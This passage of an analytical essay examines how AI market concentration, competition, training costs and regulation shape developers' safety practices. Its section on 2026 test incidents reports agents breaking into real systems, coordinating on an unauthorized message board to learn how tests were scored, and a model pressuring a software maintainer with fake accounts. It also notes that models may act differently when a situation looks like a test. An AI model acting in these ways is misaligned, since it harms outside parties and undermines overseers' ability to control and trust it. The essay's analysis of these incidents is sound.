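Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's is correct, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may be slower to raise a concern, and the researchers said they feared this had already happened. The effect on testing is uncertain, since OpenAI let outside evaluators into the company the following month.

Recruitment could make differences between developers last. If people who worry about AI risk prefer to work at the company they consider most careful, that company will have more staff who press for caution, and they will attract more like them. Amodei believes Anthropic's safety practices help it hire. But a good reputation evidently doesn't keep everyone who cares about safety. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers resigned publicly from both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February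 2026.

### How rivalry could produce the differences

An economist who thinks market structure shapes developers' behavior can reasonably reply that competition can make companies differ. Suppose all models cost the same, and 60 of every 100 customers prefer a model with few restrictions while 40 prefer one from a careful developer. Each group divides evenly among the firms that offer what it prefers, and customers who can't find what they prefer still buy something.

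Suppose 60 of 100 customers prefer developers with few restrictions and 40 prefer careful ones. With two developers, both do best by having few restrictions and getting 50 customers each, because one that switched to being careful would get only 40. With three, one will choose to be careful, because it gets 40 customers while the other two get 30 each. With five, two will be careful, and all five get 20. Market structure determines how many developers are careful in this example, but their histories and aims may determine which ones. More competitors also mean more variety, so a merger could remove the only careful developer.

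There is some evidence that caution helps developers commercially. Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its six-week delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have thought the delay would please business customers or cost little, or they may have been reacting to other news. In September, Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what Anthropic and OpenAI had to gain from warning the public about their own products, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*. Marketing is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which lost it a large customer, though the refusal may have impressed other customers.

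Leading developers may also be the only ones that can be cautious without falling behind. The three companies at the top of the index are also among the most capable developers, and Anthropic was ahead of its rivals both when it restricted Mythos and when it delayed its next model. One of the promises to delay in Anthropic's policy depends on the company having a significant lead. Moonshot is a partial exception. It trails the best American developers, but Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked Moonshot's model first among open-weight models in December.

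Finally, a wide spread between developers can hide a strong influence that affects them all. Suppose three developers would test a new model for eight, six and four weeks in a calm market, but a race halves those times to four, three and two weeks. A researcher who saw only the shorter times would find that one developer tests twice as long as another and might conclude that market structure hardly matters, even though the race had halved all testing. Every frontier developer is in the same race, so comparing them with one another can't reveal its effect on the group, and the index has the same limitation.

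### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different behavior when something changes.

| What changes or differs | If the developer's own aims matter most | If caution is a way to win customers | If only leaders can afford caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival overtakes a careful developer | It stays careful | It stays careful while customers reward it | It becomes less careful |
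| New people take control, but the market stays the same | Conduct may change a lot | Little change | Little change |
| Some safeguards are invisible to customers | They are about as strong as visible ones | They are weaker than visible ones | They weaken when the lead shrinks |

Safeguards that customers can't inspect, such as security for model weights, may be the most informative. The index has little information on weight security, but the evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic are in a position to examine safeguards of this kind. If a developer with a reputation for care neglected its security, market positioning would be the more likely explanation for that reputation.

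To measure a pressure that all developers share, researchers would have to either follow each developer over time and check whether it tests less when a rival gets close, or copy the Texas bank study and compare one company's products. If Google tests a chatbot less thoroughly than an equally risky model for which it has no close rival, the difference can't come from Google's founders or culture, because those are the same for both.

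Anthropic's delay will offer an early test of whether only market leaders can be cautious. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." If a rival takes the lead before then and Anthropic still extends the delay, it will be harder to argue that only leaders can be cautious. If Anthropic starts training on schedule, only its evaluators and staff are likely to be able to tell outsiders whether it finished the safety work or gave in to competitive pressure.

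## How technology shapes both the market and safety conduct

Large passenger jets cost billions of dollars to develop, so very few companies make them. A faulty jet can also kill hundreds of people, so the makers test each design for years. Furniture is cheap to design and rarely dangerous, so thousands of companies make it with little testing. A researcher who compared the two industries would find more testing in the concentrated one. But the technology explains both the number of firms and the amount of testing, so merging the furniture makers wouldn't give them a reason to test their products for years.

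The same may be true of AI. If frontier models are expensive to build, few companies can build them. If the models are also capable enough to cause serious harm, those companies need safeguards that makers of weaker models don't. Concentration and careful conduct would then rise together without either causing the other. A technology that let followers catch up cheaply could produce both a crowded market and hasty testing.

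### Why a bigger market may not hold more firms

Demsetz thought that industries became concentrated when some firms found ways to lower their costs. John Sutton asked why some industries stay concentrated no matter how much they grow. His book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) combined game theory with studies of twenty food and drink markets in six countries. It distinguished exogenous sunk costs, which are fixed by technology, such as the price of the smallest efficient plant, from endogenous sunk costs, which firms choose, such as spending on advertising or research that makes buyers prefer their products.

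Suppose customers spend a total of *S* a year on a product, and *n* equal firms choose how much to produce. Under standard assumptions about demand, each firm's margin is 1/*n* of the price, so it earns *S* ÷ *n*² before sunk costs. Firms enter until these earnings just cover each firm's sunk cost. If that cost is $1 billion a year, a $16 billion market supports four firms and a $64 billion market supports eight.

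Now suppose firms can also pay for quality, at a cost proportional to quality raised to the power β. A 1 percent improvement takes sales from every rival and earns a firm an extra 2*S*(*n* − 1)² ÷ *n*³ percent. It raises the firm's spending by β percent. The firm stops improving when the gain equals the cost, and entry stops when spending equals *S* ÷ *n*². Together these conditions give

2(*n* − 1)² = β*n*

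*S* has dropped out, so the number of firms doesn't depend on the size of the market. If β is 4.5, which means that doubling quality multiplies its cost by about 23, there are always four firms.

| Customers' yearly spending | Firms, if the sunk cost is fixed at $1 billion | Firms, if they can pay for quality | What each firm then spends on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | 4 | 4 | $1 billion |
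| $64 billion | 8 | 4 | $4 billion |
| $1,600 billion | 40 | 4 | $100 billion |

A better product is worth more in a bigger market, so the four firms keep raising their spending, and a fifth firm would have to match that spending.

Supermarkets fit this pattern well. In *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?*, Ellickson divided nearly all of the United States into 51 markets and found that four to six firms took most of the sales in each, whatever its size. Bigger markets did have more firms, but the extra ones ran low-quality stores. *Innovation and Market Structure* found strong support for the theory in the chemical industry. Symeonidis studied British manufacturing and found that larger markets were less concentrated where sunk costs were exogenous, but that this relationship did not hold in industries with heavy advertising or research.

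Sutton's theory sets only a minimum level of concentration, and mergers or history can push a real market well above it. The minimum depends on what Sutton called alpha, which is how much a firm can benefit from its research spending. Alpha is high when one better product can win customers across the whole market, and low when customers want many different things. Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations*, a review of Sutton's later book on technology, praised the theory but said it had some trouble with messy evidence.

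Research spending and concentration are both outcomes in this theory, so a correlation between them doesn't prove that either causes the other. Sheldon urges the same caution about biotechnology in *The Biotechnology Sector*, and the caution also applies to safety spending.

### Training costs and market tipping

Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) explains why AI might become an industry of this kind. A developer pays a large fixed cost to pretrain a model, a smaller one to adapt it to each kind of work, and relatively little to answer each query. Its cost per customer therefore falls as it gains customers. One model can also edit text, check code and plan holidays, so a developer can spread the cost of pretraining over many industries.

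When Korinek and Vipra wrote, spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. Higher spending reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but the market was growing too, and they couldn't tell which would grow faster. Sutton's theory suggests that developers spend more because they expect a bigger market, so the number of frontier developers may change little.

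Korinek and Vipra also consider whether the market could tip, leaving one firm or a few with nearly all of it. Many digital platforms competed fiercely for years, at a loss, before the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Four forces helped to tip those markets, and they apply to AI to different degrees:

- Economies of scale and scope are similarly large.
- Network effects are much weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join.
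- Data from users helps developers improve their models, but it isn't the main source of better quality.
- Users' reluctance to switch protects a leader in both cases.

AI adds an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster and pull further ahead. The loop weakens if each new advance is much harder than the last.

Forecasts of this market have gone out of date quickly. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an April draft of Korinek and Vipra (2024), described OpenAI and Google as far ahead of everyone else. By November, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and users preferred OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked developer's only 58 percent of the time. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. But platform markets were also fiercely competitive early on, so rivalry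 among AI developers today doesn't rule out tipping later.

### When better algorithms replace computing power

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in models' capabilities. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) adds that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish as saying that some of these models advanced the frontier and some took far fewer operations.

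If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. Korinek and Vipra give a similar figure, $130 million, for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. If this training cost had kept tripling every year, it would have reached about $3.5 billion by 2026.

Even when training runs are cheap, reaching the frontier remains expensive. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations in two well-known models and finds that the computing power needed to develop the most demanding ones doubled every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) similarly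 assumes that investment in computing power drives algorithmic progress. The main sunk cost may therefore have moved from the final training run to the research behind it.

Sutton's theory also implies that better algorithms don't necessarily bring in more frontier developers. Suppose that in the earlier example, every firm can reach any given quality for a sixth of the cost. The equation for the number of firms doesn't change, so there are still four. Each spends as much as before, but its products are about 50 percent better.

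Better algorithms help followers much more than leaders, because a follower only has to match an older model. Estimates of how much computing power they save vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year, while earlier work had found about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put the gain for followers at 16 to 60 times a year. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that most of that result came from a few models whose makers had used computing power wastefully.

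| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost of matching a $100 million model after six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $58 million | $33 million |
| 6 times | $41 million | $17 million |
| 16 times | $25 million | $6 million |
| 60 times | $13 million | $2 million |

Fast imitation can make developers less careful even if the number of frontier developers stays the same. Suppose a new model will earn $500 million a month until others match it, and has a 5 percent chance of a fault that would end its sales at once. A month of testing before release would remove the fault but use up a month of the lead. If the lead lasts 24 months, the developer expects to earn $11.5 billion with the test and $11.4 billion without it, so it runs the test. If the lead lasts six months, it expects $2.5 billion with the test and $2.85 billion without it, so it skips the test.

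The intelligence feedback loop, by contrast, would make leads longer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released. The November model was well ahead of the best one on sale. Anthropic's researchers may be able to use it while their rivals can't. But OpenAI's charts also include an unreleased November model, so this isn't evidence that one company is pulling away.

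### Four possible markets and a bust

Gahntz (2026) argues in *Who Wins AI?* that the market's structure is still unsettled and depends on how interchangeable models become and how much capital a company needs to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains most, besides chip and computing suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Companies that build applications |
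| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A great deal | Owners of infrastructure, with an opening for applications |
| Specialized Frontiers | No, in fields that need special data | Little | Companies with data and expertise in one field |
| Big AI | No | A great deal | Frontier developers and big technology companies |

Chip and computing suppliers do well in all four. Only Big AI would justify what investors now pay for frontier developers.

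Gahntz is concerned with who captures the value of AI, but the scenarios also matter for safety. Big AI and Brent Crude AI could have the same few developers and the same HHI, but only in Big AI would those developers have large profits to protect. In Brent Crude AI, customers would buy the cheapest model, so a developer would have little money to spare and would lose sales if its safeguards raised its price. Price competition may even explain why there are so few firms. Symeonidis found that tougher price competition made British industries more concentrated, presumably because fewer firms could cover their sunk costs. If so, conduct shapes structure, the reverse of what Bain's followers usually assumed.

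In Generic AI, many companies could build a capable model, so one company's caution would achieve little. Specialized Frontiers resembles a market with a low alpha. For example, a developer of medical AI might compete with only two others, all selling to hospitals that care a lot about errors.

A financial crash could also change the market's structure, even if the technology stayed the same. West (2026) testified to the US Senate that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier. Morgan Stanley expected big technology companies to spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but to generate only half of that in cash. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

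Past busts also left behind railroads and cables that many other businesses could use. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that an AI bust would probably not spread benefits as widely, because the owners of AI infrastructure are better placed to keep the gains. It suggests that open-weight models could be an exception, since anyone could keep using them after their developers failed.

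### Safeguards that follow capability

Technology affects safety conduct more directly when developers tie their safeguards to what a model can do, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their frameworks. In 2025, several companies also added safeguards against biological weapons after their models became more capable, regardless of how the number of competitors had changed.

Suppose that over three years, rising costs reduce the number of frontier developers from eight to four. In the same period, their models become able to write working cyberattacks, and the average test before release grows from two weeks to six. The new capability could explain the longer tests, since eight developers with such models might have tested for just as long. A researcher who looked only at the number of developers and the length of tests might attribute the change to concentration.

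Technology also limits which safety agreements developers can usefully make. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures in return, but pointed out that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within a limit on loss and still build a much more capable model. As more progress comes from that later stage, an agreement based on loss becomes less useful, even if only a few developers need to sign it.

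### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from four rival companies entered real computer systems during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

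Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar incidents at Meta and Google.

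These four companies differ a good deal in their finances, owners and safety grades. That suggests a shared cause and makes it harder to blame one company's culture or lack of money.

The technology may explain the incidents. All four developers had trained models to persist at difficult tasks, and the models had become good enough at hacking to get into real systems. A model from 2023 could have had the same internet connection without breaking into anything. If so, similar incidents should occur wherever people test such models, including outside the industry.

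In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The test was unusually permissive because the institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. But a race for customers can't directly explain those decisions, since the institute is a government body that sells no models.

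The other possible explanation is haste. Several of the failures involved ordinary security, such as a test environment with an internet connection that nobody had noticed. Companies knew how to isolate computers long before 2026, and with more time they might have checked their test environments more carefully. The institute's incident doesn't rule out haste, because government testers may also hurry to keep up with frequent releases. But a configuration error doesn't prove haste, since careful engineers make mistakes too.

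The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. After OpenAI's attack became public, other companies had good reason to search their own records, so some of the cluster may reflect closer attention. Nobody has published how many tests each company ran, so it is impossible to compare their failure rates.

The technology probably explains why these incidents began when they did, while haste may explain why the models' isolation had not kept pace with their abilities. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often, so the technology doesn't make such behavior inevitable. But their outputs more often described the situation as a test, and the models may behave differently when it doesn't look like one.

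### How safety measures change the market

Safety measures can affect who competes. Korinek and Vipra note that the EU's AI Act requires risk management and extensive documentation, which may be a heavier burden for small developers. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 percent of it, while one with $100 million spends 20 percent. But the Act requires developers to disclose more about their models, which could help newcomers learn from the leaders.

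Measures that promote competition can weaken safety. Governments could slow the intelligence feedback loop by making leading developers share their research or give outsiders quick access to their best tools. Korinek and Vipra warn that such measures, like publishing a model's weights, may become unacceptable if the models are dangerous enough.

Restricting access to a model for safety reasons can also affect competition. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, it reduced the risk of misuse, but its own researchers kept access. If the model helped them build its successor, the restriction also increased the company's lead. The selected organizations gained an advantage over competitors that had to wait. Korinek and Vipra had raised the same concern about OpenAI giving Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4.

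The US government now also has a large influence on releases. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic that month, based on export controls, kept the company's two most advanced models off the market from June 12 to July 1. The article concludes that the Commerce Department's order and the government's request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 amount to licensing in practice.

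A 30-day wait that applied to every developer could reduce the pressure to hurry, because nobody would lose customers to a rival that skipped it. It would help much less if some developers could avoid it. A Chinese open-weight developer six months behind could close a sixth of the gap during the wait. When the government stopped only one company's models in June, that company's rivals gained 19 days to win its customers. In November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). Companies with experienced lawyers and good government contacts can cope with this uncertainty more easily than newcomers.

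A rule based on computing power can exempt the developers with the most efficient algorithms, even when their models are as dangerous as those the rule covers. Anthropic once supported a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as a starting point for regulation. McCandlish now says that relying on this threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家, and Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ since June. Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than most other developers, so the lower threshold would probably affect it more.

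### Separating technology from structure

To separate these explanations, researchers need cases where either the technology or the market changed while the other stayed about the same. Government institutes and universities are useful because they can test the same models without selling anything. If they isolate their tests as badly as companies do, commercial rivalry is unlikely to be the main cause of the poor isolation. The UK incident is one such case, but researchers would need dozens, and a count of the tests that went well.

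Comparing models from the same company can also help separate the effects of capability and rivalry. Suppose a developer releases two models a few weeks apart, with the same rivals, and only the second can write working cyberattacks. If it tests the first for two weeks and the second for eight, capability is the likely reason for the longer testing. If it instead tests either model for eight weeks when no rival is about to release one, but for two weeks when a rival is, rivalry matters more.

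A bust like the one Wheeler describes would change the market suddenly. If a developer failed because its investors ran out of money, researchers could check whether the remaining developers began testing for longer. Researchers would have to allow for the survivors' own financial trouble, which might lead those companies to cut safety spending. If a newly published algorithm let several companies catch up, researchers could check whether developers began testing for less time, provided the algorithm did not also make the leaders' models more dangerous.

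All these comparisons require records of how long developers tested, what they found and what they knew about their rivals' plans. Even evaluators with unusual access can't always publish such details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which bears on the intelligence feedback loop. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.
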